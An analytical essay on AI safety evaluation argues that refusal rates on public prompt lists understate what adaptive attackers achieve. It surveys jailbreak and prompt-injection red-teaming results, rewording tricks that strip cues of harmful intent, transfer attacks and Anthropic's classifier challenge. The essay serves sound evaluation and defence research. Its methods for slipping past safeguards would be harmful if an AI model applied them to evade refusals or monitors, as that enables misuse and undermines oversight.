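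The remaining two used *adversarial training*, in which developers train the classifier to withstand attacks generated during training. One kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to invalidate its claims. So defences do not always fail, but they point out that a defender has to rule out every attack, when a single successful one is enough to break the defence.

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into rules for evaluation. A defence needs a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Evaluators should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and should design new attacks against it instead of running old ones with their usual settings. They shouldn't test only with attacks that the developer used in training. They should also record, for each case, whether any attack succeeded. If two attacks each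 work on a different half of the harmful requests, the average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every request.

Most refusal tests break the first rule because they don't specify an attacker. AILuminate describes its users but leaves out expert attackers.

The rules are stricter than some safeguards need. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as long as it takes. Real attackers run out of time, money and patience, and a company that hosts its own model can close the accounts of people who keep triggering its classifiers. A safeguard that falls only after months of expert work may be good enough for many purposes. In the notation above, M(B) may stay low for any B within a real attacker's means. Whether it does depends on how fast M grows with B, and a refusal rate provides no information about that growth.

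### The defence is fixed before the attack is chosen

The order in which the two sides choose makes a difference even when both are equally clever. Let s(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. For any set of attacks and defences,

max over a of [min over d of s(a, d)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of s(a, d)]

An attack's success rate can depend on whether the attacker or the defender commits first. Suppose there are two attacks and two defences, and each defence stops a different attack but does nothing against the other. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the matching defence and the success rate is 0%. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the attack that the defence doesn't stop and succeeds 100% of the time.

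The prompts in a fixed test set already exist, so the developer can train and adjust the model until it declines them, and the score measures how well that worked. After release, attackers can choose their prompts in response to the finished model. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, object to the common practice of testing a new safeguard on a stored collection of published jailbreaks that worked on some earlier model. They used their own attacks to bypass 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

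They also argue that robustness is harder to test in language models than it was in image classifiers. Automated attacks on image classifiers took little compute and reliably broke defences, so a defence that withstood them had at least passed a demanding test. Automated attacks on language models are slow and take a lot of compute, and human experts regularly do better. When an automated attack fails, it may have been too weak to show whether the model is robust.

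Once developers notice a jailbreak, they can retrain the model or update a classifier. The attacker can then choose new prompts in response, and he keeps whatever he obtained before the fix. How much harm that does depends on how quickly the developer notices the jailbreak. A developer that has published a model's files can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

Keeping the safeguard secret is not a reliable way for a developer to avoid committing itself. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. A password can meet both conditions, but the boundary of a safety classifier does badly on the second, because every blocked or answered prompt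 reveals something about where the boundary lies.

### One success can be shared

In the toy example, the user in the bottom row got the jailbreak from someone else. If 1,000 people search independently and each has a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If that person posts it, everyone who reads the post has the same chance of success per attempt as the person who found it. Real searchers copy each other's ideas, so their chances aren't independent and the true probability is lower. Even so, a typical user's ability to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to what that user can obtain.

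*Do Anything Now* (2023) traced how jailbreak prompts spread that year. They usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached dedicated websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, more of them appeared on websites that offered jailbreak prompts bundled with a model as a service. One family of prompts spread much more slowly, taking 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 to reach websites, because its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. A developer can read and block a public jailbreak, so people with serious plans have a reason to keep theirs private. When they do, neither the developer nor the public learns that the safeguard has failed.

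A jailbreak that works on one model can also work on another. Carlini and colleagues report that adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool another with a different design and training data. An attacker who gets a similar result with language models can search for jailbreaks on a model he runs himself, where no company sees the failed attempts.

Some evidence suggests that most people who try jailbreaks are not expert searchers. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared ordinary chats with successful and unsuccessful jailbreak attempts on several measures of textual complexity and found negligible differences. Cliff's delta, which is 0 for identical groups and 1 or −1 for groups that don't overlap, averaged 0.016 over 36 comparisons. The replies also became less toxic over time while users' messages stayed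 equally complex, which the paper attributes to better safeguards. But a prompt's complexity doesn't show how much work went into finding it, or whether the user copied it from someone else.

### Public prompts and familiar wording

The argument so far assumes that a test fairly represents some population of prompts. Public lists have a further problem, because models can learn from them. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) collects documented cases from tests of other abilities. A bug in a filtering script let several benchmarks into the training data of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and OpenAI later stopped using a benchmark called BIG-bench after finding that parts of it had got into its training data by mistake. Keeping test material out is hard even for a careful developer because, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people copy new benchmarks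 into code repositories, forums and derived datasets soon after release.

Contamination lets a model memorise the answers to a mathematics test. But a model gains little from seeing a refusal test's prompts in web text, because the correct response to every harmful prompt is much the same. Refusal training is more likely to contaminate the test. If developers train a model to decline the public prompts, or others modelled on them, the model may learn to recognise how such requests are phrased.

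Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, looked for such a style in AdvBench and HarmBench, two prompt lists from which researchers have built many others. Both lists overuse what the paper calls triggering cues, words and phrases that make bad intent obvious, such as "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter had a language model remove the cues while keeping each prompt's harmful aim, then sent both versions to ten models. On AdvBench, the mean attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew harmful help, was 3.86% with the cues and 87.54% without them. On HarmBench, it was 10.55% with the cues and 79.10% without them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the best score on the original AdvBench prompts, with no harmful replies, but had the worst score on the reworded ones, giving harmful help 95.65% of the time.

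AdvBench also contains many similar prompts, and only 207 of the 520 were left when Golchin and Wetter treated these as duplicates. If only those 207 count as independent trials, the upper bound that Kaur calculated for a model that refuses every AdvBench prompt rises from 0.57% to 1.4%, even without considering attackers.

These figures need some caution, partly because Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells training and evaluation data and so has an interest in the shortcomings of free lists. The same OpenAI model also reworded the prompts and judged the replies, although Golchin and Wetter report a comparison with human raters. They counted a reworded attack as successful only if the reply was both unsafe and of practical use. This was a stricter standard than they applied to the original prompts, so the scoring rules don't explain the rise.

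Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with other material in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. They had a model rewrite harmful requests from AILuminate in unfamiliar literary and scholarly styles, then tried them on 31 models without tailoring the prompts to any of them. The attack success rate rose from 3.84% to about 55%. The results varied widely by company. Anthropic's models gave harmful help on 16.73% of the restyled prompts, a rise of 14 percentage points, while the rate for Moonshot AI's models rose by 72.5 points. Because the restyled prompts are also a fixed set, even the 16.73% figure doesn't estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

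Safety classifiers can also do worse on new prompts than on published ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public classifiers on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 that he had newly written. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the published prompts, fell from 91.0% correct to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young says he can't prove that the classifiers had been trained on the published prompts, and the two sets differ in other ways. He wrote the new prompts to look innocent, and a sensible classifier might rightly allow one of his examples, which asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. The published set also included hundreds of harmless chats, which raised the scores of classifiers that rarely block anything.

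In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), five Qwen3.5 models kept most of their refusals when particular words in harmful prompts were swapped. The swaps removed between 8% and 20% of refusals, with the smallest loss in the largest model, and raised the share of replies that an automated judge labelled harmful by at most 2.6 percentage points. Golchin and Wetter, and Galisai and colleagues, found much larger effects from recasting whole requests, which suggests that the models respond more to the general manner of a request than to single words.

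None of these experiments can separate contamination from the simpler explanation that models handle blunt requests well because developers train them on such requests. The distinction makes no difference to an attacker, but it should matter to a developer who wants a fair average, because only contamination makes the score wrong for the population it is meant to describe.

### When an average does say something about attackers

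A high failure rate is informative because an attacker's best prompt works at least as well as the average one. If a model gives harmful help on a large share of openly harmful prompts, attackers need no skill. One of Young's classifiers, LlamaGuard-3-8B, caught only 21.8% of the harmful prompts in his whole collection, which is enough to conclude that it would stop very few determined people. The conclusion holds only for the kinds of harm where the failures occurred. A model that often gives harmful answers about drug doses may still decline every request about nerve agents, so readers can draw this conclusion only if the developer publishes results by category.

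A single failure is also informative, whatever the average refusal rate. If one of 100,000 test prompts produces dangerous and accurate instructions, the developer has a prompt that disproves the claim that nobody can obtain them. Fixing that failure shows much less, because the model may still fail on other prompts, as the program that had memorized its old failures did.

Random or exhaustive testing can also settle the question when there are few possible inputs. A tester who tries all 100,000 phrasings in the toy example is certain to find the bad one. If a service lets users choose only from a menu of questions, a tester could come close to this by running each question several times, since replies vary by chance. Free text allows far too many prompts for this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word-pieces, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 pieces. Most are gibberish, but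 nobody has a way to list the ones that aren't.

A mathematical proof could replace testing every input. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues describe proofs that no change below a certain size will alter the label of a particular image. Each proof covers only that image, and in 2019 the computation was often infeasible even for networks of modest size. Text adds another difficulty, because an attacker can rewrite his whole request and still be asking for the same thing, so a guarantee about small changes to a prompt would not cover most of what he can do.

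## How large is the gap when both are measured?

Published refusal rates and attack success rates usually come from different models, harmful requests and judges, so the difference between them may have little to do with attackers. A few experiments keep the model or the defence the same and change only the test.

Many of these experiments study *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an e-mail, file or web page that an innocent user's model will read, hoping that the model will follow them. The usual target is an *agent*, a model that can act through tools such as a mailbox. An agent that ignores planted instructions isn't refusing its user, so these experiments bear only indirectly on refusal rates. But the testers face the same problem, because they have a stored list of attacks and an attacker can write new ones.

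### Twelve published defences

In the largest comparison, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, testing two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Some of the defences add wording to the prompt, some retrain the model on known attacks, some use a separate classifier, and two rely on a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know. The paper first appeared in October 2025 and is on the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference. The conference lists the researchers' affiliations as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others.

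The researchers picked the attacks they expected to work best against each defence. They had three kinds of automated attack, all of which use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one, and they also ran a competition for human attackers. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Most of the defences' own papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

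An attacking model that learned by trial and error got harmful output for 98% of requests against RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds protective text to the prompt, and for 100% against Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains the defended model. The attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts at each request, whereas a typical refusal test makes one attempt. The requests came from HarmBench, the public list that Golchin and Wetter later criticised for its wording.

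For prompt injection, the cleanest comparison uses 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, chat and travel tasks. In each scenario an agent has a legitimate task and comes across a planted instruction while doing it. The fixed test used one stored attack text. The automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and saw how the agent responded. Each cell gives the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the planted instruction, first under the stored attack and then under the search:

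| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | PIGuard | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 61% | 23% → 95% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 64% | 0% → 84% |

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, PIGuard is a classifier that looks for planted instructions, and MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions. MetaSecAlign, itself one of the 12 defences, is a version of Llama 3.3 retrained to ignore planted instructions.

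The stored attack was a misleading test of which defences work. Retraining Llama into MetaSecAlign cut the stored attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but cut the search's only from 100% to 96%. The stored attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini in all eight configurations that the researchers tried, so it couldn't show whether any added defence helped. The search's success rate in those configurations ranged from 47% to 81%. PIGuard reduced the search's success the most, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

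These results vary a little more than the paper's summary suggests. Nasr and colleagues report a success rate above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. That is about right for three of the four models, but against GPT-5 Mini the search reached 47% and 69%. They think a larger budget would close the difference, which is plausible but still a prediction.

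The set-up also gave the attacker advantages that would not always exist outside a laboratory. The fixed attack in the table is a single stored text, which is about the weakest baseline possible. When attacking classifiers, the search received the classifier's confidence score, which few real services would reveal. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much it would cost to break. They also left out defences in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios. Those defences suit only some tasks, but their omission means that twelve failures out of twelve doesn't show that every possible defence would fail.

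Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker considerably. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no information about how MELON works, and in 95% when it had the full description.

### Hundreds of people against one program

The human competition offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants. They wrote planted instructions one at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. The participants and the search both attempted 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model. The search succeeded on 69% of these, and each of the 29 had at least one participant who succeeded.

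Much of that advantage came from the number of people involved. Up to several hundred worked on each combination, while the search had a single run, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that more runs would probably have helped it. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The same attempts in the competition also give very different results under different measures of success. Against GPT-5 Mini behind Prompt Sandwiching, 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash behind Spotlighting, 43.7% did. Both defences count as broken if a single success is enough. The share of successful submissions also depends on who took part, since beginners and people who resubmit the same text many times lower it. In several of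 the competition's challenges, that share was higher with a defence than without one, probably more because the submissions differed than because the defence made the model more vulnerable.

Nasr and colleagues call for researchers who propose a defence to spend time trying to break it by hand, because they know best where it is weak, and to publish code that makes it easy for others to try. They also say that companies should keep using human red-teamers and give them the details of every defence. Evaluators should not rely on an automated judge alone, because one attacking model in the experiments learned to raise its score through repetition that didn't reveal any weakness in the defence. The team therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. In their experience, defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public test sets are often among the easiest to break. Even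 a good evaluation can't prove that a defence is robust, only that serious attempts to break it failed.

### Attacks written for one model

Some of the search's lead over a stored attack comes from having up to 800 tries at the same scenario. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), removes most of that advantage.

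Its staff tested agents running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known AgentDojo attacks much better than the previous version. Together with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, they wrote new attacks for this model using a random part of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment. They then tested the attacks on held-out tasks from the same environment. The strongest known attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%.

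The red-teamers had not practised on the scored tasks, so the 81% can't be the result of retrying one case until an attack succeeded. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they exploited something about the model rather than a quirk of the office tasks. The experiment covers only one model, from 2024. The held-back tasks were the user's legitimate ones, and the red-teamers already knew what they wanted the agent to do.

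An average over planted instructions can also mix trivial and serious harm. In a separate set of five instructions, CAISI counted sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger alongside stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%. The file theft succeeded much less often, but the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program.

Attackers can also benefit from feedback during the attack, which is a separate advantage from preparation beforehand. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attacker sees each reply and can change its approach for up to 15 rounds, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. With the same scenarios, models and scoring, the attack success rate is 0–1% if only the attacker's first turn counts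 and 8.3–19.0% if all 15 rounds count.

Some of the rise may come from repetition rather than adaptation, because the defender has no memory and each of the 15 rounds is a separate chance. An attacker who learned nothing and had a 1% chance in each round would succeed 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%, of the time, which is in the middle of the measured range. An attacker who gets 15 rounds but never sees the replies would be the right control for separating learning from repetition.

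The benchmark's detailed results show that models with similar averages can differ widely on individual scenarios. Attackers had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 8.3% and 11.1%, but on one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. There were few trials, and the 95% interval for the Opus figure is 36% to 80%, but the two models' intervals don't overlap. The models' ranking also changed from scenario to scenario. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with only one can miss more than half of them.

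### What 25 rewordings can hide

Rewording a request exposes some failures even when the rewordings aren't adapted to the model's replies. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) started from harmful requests that two OpenAI models had already refused, 66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o. The requests concerned malicious software and related text, such as ransom notes. (The title uses "prompt injection" broadly, for requests that come from the user.) Heverin wrote 25 variations of each request in advance and classified the replies by hand as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

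The models refused 94.7% and 95.6% of the variations. But for 31.8% of the original requests, GPT-4.1 complied at least partially with one or more of the 25 versions. For GPT-4o, the figure was 27.7%.

Those two pairs of figures describe the same replies. GPT-4.1 failed at least once on 21 of the 66 requests, averaging about four failures in 25 tries on each, and never failed on the other 45. If its failures had been spread evenly over all the requests, about 74% would have had at least one. The overall refusal rate of 95% thus combines requests that the model refused every time with a minority that it refused much less reliably. A user who sent one of those 21 requests 25 times would probably get past the refusals at least once.

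Compliance depended more on the kind of output requested than on the phrasing. GPT-4.1 complied at least partly with 24.0% of the variations that asked for ransomware text and none of those that asked for malware code. For GPT-4o, the figures were 16.0% and zero.

The third may well be too high an estimate of dangerous failures. Some variations asked for less than the original request, such as a general description without working detail, and a model might reasonably answer those. Partial compliance also counted as a failure, although most failures were full compliance (3.58% of GPT-4.1's replies, out of 5.28%). Some replies may have changed by chance, as many did when Larsen repeated requests word for word. Both of Heverin's models are also old now.

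### Lists of known attacks

Testing every new model with human experts or a long automated search takes a lot of work. An easier option is to collect known jailbreak techniques and apply the same collection to every model.

MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, measured both in October 2025. According to its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, it scored 39 text models on the ordinary AILuminate test, then again with a standard set of jailbreaks applied, and called the difference the Resilience Gap. The average score fell by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of the 39 models got a lower grade. For five models that also accept images, tested against a different baseline, the average fell by 25.27 points.

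The same automated evaluator judged the ordinary and jailbroken replies, so its leniency or strictness can't explain the drop unless it treats the two differently. That is possible because jailbreaks often change the form of a reply. MLCommons released the benchmark as a draft, version 0.5, and lists better evaluator accuracy among the improvements it planned for version 1.0. The drop is also an average over 39 models, so it may differ a lot from the drop for any one of them.

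In July 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with test results that allow comparisons between current flagship models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques into complete attacks. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

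They also sent each of the 360 requests to the model ten times without a jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any reply was harmful.

| Model | Requests answered without a jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 |
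| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 |

One study tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same requests, evaluators and attacks. Without a jailbreak, each model answered one request in 360, even after ten tries per request, so a refusal test would rank them as equals. Using known techniques, the researchers found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the refusals came from the companies' services rather than the models. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request to Fable 5 before the model generated anything. For biology, all four companies' services blocked at least 80% of plain requests, and random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. This is consistent with the idea that a separate layer of blocking helps. But blocking doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro had universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons and GPT-5.6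 Sol didn't, since both services let nearly all the plain requests through to the model.

Errors by the automated evaluators are unlikely to have reversed the ranking. People on the team labelled 600 replies and found that the evaluators had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful replies were accurate, so the results show that safeguards failed but not how much the replies would help anyone.

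### Why a list of attacks gives only a lower bound

A list of jailbreaks is still a fixed test set, although it imitates hostile users instead of naive ones. Let L be the set of attacks on the list and S the set of all attacks that a particular attacker could devise. If he can also use everything on the list, then

max over a in L of s(a) ≤ max over a in S of s(a)

where s(a) is the success rate of attack a against the model. The best result on the list is a lower bound on what he can achieve, provided that the judge was right about the successes and the developer hasn't since blocked the attack. A high result is therefore strong evidence of weakness, and a low one is weak evidence of strength.

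The tests found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many could remain among the untested combinations. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. If the 1,000 random combinations are treated as a fair sample, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of all valid combinations are universal jailbreaks. That would still allow about 300,000 of them.

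Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, they estimate a cost above $14,200 in any one domain, if such a jailbreak exists. The $14,200 lower bound applies to random search with FAR.AI's own tools, so someone who searches more intelligently could pay less, and someone without the tools could pay more.

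The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which query a model repeatedly and adjust to its responses, because Timm and colleagues had the resources to run such a search for a handful of requests but not for 1,500 combinations and 360 requests. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The standard therefore omits the attacks that matter most for the two models that passed. Timm and colleagues claim that a model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art protection, but they explicitly do not claim that a model that passes is secure.

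The source of a list of attacks also matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. They broke every model at least once, but some far more often than others. In later tests, attacks that had worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A list of attacks that beat last year's models will therefore underestimate a stronger new model's weakness by more than it underestimates an old model's.

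### Effort, scoring, goals and age

The gaps in these studies range from less than 20 percentage points in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues to 98 for MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting. They don't measure the same thing, so they can't be averaged into one correction for a refusal rate.

Some of the difference is clearly due to the attacker. In FAR.AI's test, the random and expert combinations used the same 67 techniques against the same requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those picked by one experienced red-teamer. For Grok 4.5, the shares were 6.3% and 77%. The red-teamer did not tailor these choices to any particular model, so the difference is the effect of general experience. CAISI's rise from 11% to 81% also reflects skill, but skill applied to one model.

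Other differences come from how results are counted. Heverin's 5% and 32% describe the same replies, counted first per reply and then per request. The second figure is about six times the first, with the same attacker. A comparison between a refusal rate per reply and an attack success rate over many attempts includes this effect. Attackers who can keep trying do benefit from it, but it is not evidence of ingenuity.

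Judges can also inflate the measured attack success rate. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in which five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if at least four judges agreed, because a single judge tends to report successes that don't hold up.

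Their campaign still produced 620 confirmed harmful replies from Fable 5, the model for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because the campaign covered 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories and counted single successes, while FAR.AI tested five domains that developers guard most heavily and required one technique to work on three-quarters of the requests in a domain. A model can resist universal jailbreaks on weapons and still sometimes comply with harmful requests on less guarded subjects. Anyone who quotes either result as a measure of Fable 5's robustness has to add which harms it covers and what counted as success.

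The effect of model age is harder to separate from other factors. The largest gaps come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the two models with no universal jailbreaks are among the newest. Safeguards have probably improved, since Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also current flagships in July 2026, so a recent release does not guarantee strong resistance. The newest models also faced different attackers from the older ones. Nasr and colleagues' search could use up to 800 queries per scenario and had access to the replies, while FAR.AI fixed its combinations before the test. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks.

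## What happened when models reported as robust were released?

Researchers choose who attacks a model in their tests and for how long, but anyone can attack a system once a company opens it to the public. Two cases from 2025 have enough published detail to compare a company's earlier results with what public attackers achieved. In February, Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of safety classifiers, and people broke the safeguards within a week. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, and people claimed to have broken its safeguards within a day.

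### Anthropic's classifiers before the public challenge

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two safety classifiers, one that checks prompts and one that checks replies and can cut them off partway. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples that a language model wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that an occasional successful jailbreak would be of little help to a person without scientific training, who needs correct, detailed answers to nearly every question in the process and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

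Anthropic ran three tests on different versions of the system, and a figure for one doesn't automatically apply to the others:

| | Prototype | Updated version | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active participants in a bug bounty | 10,000 machine-generated prompts | Anyone, for a week |
| Subject | CBRN weapons, 10 questions | Chemical weapons, 10 questions | Chemical weapons, 8 questions |
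| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Not published |
| Result | Nobody got all 10 answers | Attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | Four participants got all 8 answers, one with a universal jailbreak |

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the two-month bug bounty and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that the model gave without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, although nine met it on more than six questions. When Anthropic required the same detail as the unprotected model, the best participant met that standard on six questions across all their reports.

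Sharma and colleagues estimate the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's summaries is therefore a cautious figure, but the estimate relies on hours that participants reported themselves and may still be too high.

The team traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier flagged harmful content. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but the text would have been just as useful to an attacker.

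The classifiers also made partial successes less useful. Even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16% of a sample of participants' prompts, probably because they had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers.

The original classifiers refused 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial service, so Anthropic retrained them with a much longer list of harmless content and reset their thresholds. According to Anthropic's own post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and 4.4% succeeded when the new classifiers protected it. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, although Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise on chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

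An attack success rate of 4.4% still means that about 440 prompts worked. No single technique got the model to answer all ten questions, which is the result that matters for universal jailbreaks. But the researchers set the thresholds based on how well they caught Anthropic's own collection of jailbreaks, within limits on false alarms, so the score is probably a little better than it would have been against new attacks.

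Anthropic wrote that the updated version had reached "a similar level of robustness" to the prototype. This was the weakest step in its argument, because people had attacked the prototype for two months, while the updated version had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic was using an average over stored prompts to infer that a result about determined attackers on one system also held for another. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for a further version, which followed the prototype's CBRN rules and refused about 1.74% of traffic. It did better than the prototype on prompts from the bounty, but they note that nobody in the bounty had attacked it.

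### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the classifiers, to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Two days after the start, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say whether these classifiers were exactly the same as the ones used in the automated tests, though both sets covered chemical weapons.

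Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline because it involved feeding in parts of the answer, and decided that the other two had not met its definition of one. It paid out $55,000 in all.

The demo drew 13,960 users, who held more than 800,000 chats over an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Anthropic's main figures, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, cover only the 339 users who passed at least one level. The four who finished were 1.2% of that group and 0.03% of everyone who tried. The winning team could have shared its technique, so these low percentages could be falsely reassuring.

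The bounty and the challenge contradict each other less than they seem to. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours of skilled work on average, there is about a 28% chance (e^(−4,720/3,700)) of finding none in 4,720 hours. By the rule of three, finding none in 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,600 hours. These calculations assume that every hour is an independent chance, which is wrong for people who learn as they go, and that the two systems were equally strong. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in a few thousand hours could not have ruled out finding one in the next few thousand.

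The bounty and the challenge also differed in several other ways, so it is impossible to say what let the jailbreaks through. In most of the bounty, participants could resubmit a report once, after learning which answers had passed. In the challenge, an automated grader gave much quicker feedback. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live service it could investigate accounts that keep triggering them and patch the weakness. The challenge also drew thousands more people, and its classifiers presumably blocked far less than the prototype's did.

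The evidence that the safeguards failed is good because Anthropic had the logs, reviewed the answers, and named and paid the winners, even though the result was unwelcome. However, the grader, a Claude model, declined to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic re-graded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth, and estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

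Claims by individuals on the first day were less reliable. TestingCatalog, a site that covers new AI products, posted on 3 February that it had passed all eight levels. Kowatek's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, a repost of a VentureBeat article from launch day, mentions an interface bug in the demo that let people, including a prolific jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, advance without jailbreaking the model. The bug probably explains TestingCatalog's claim too, since Anthropic found no genuine pass that early.

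### What counted as a break

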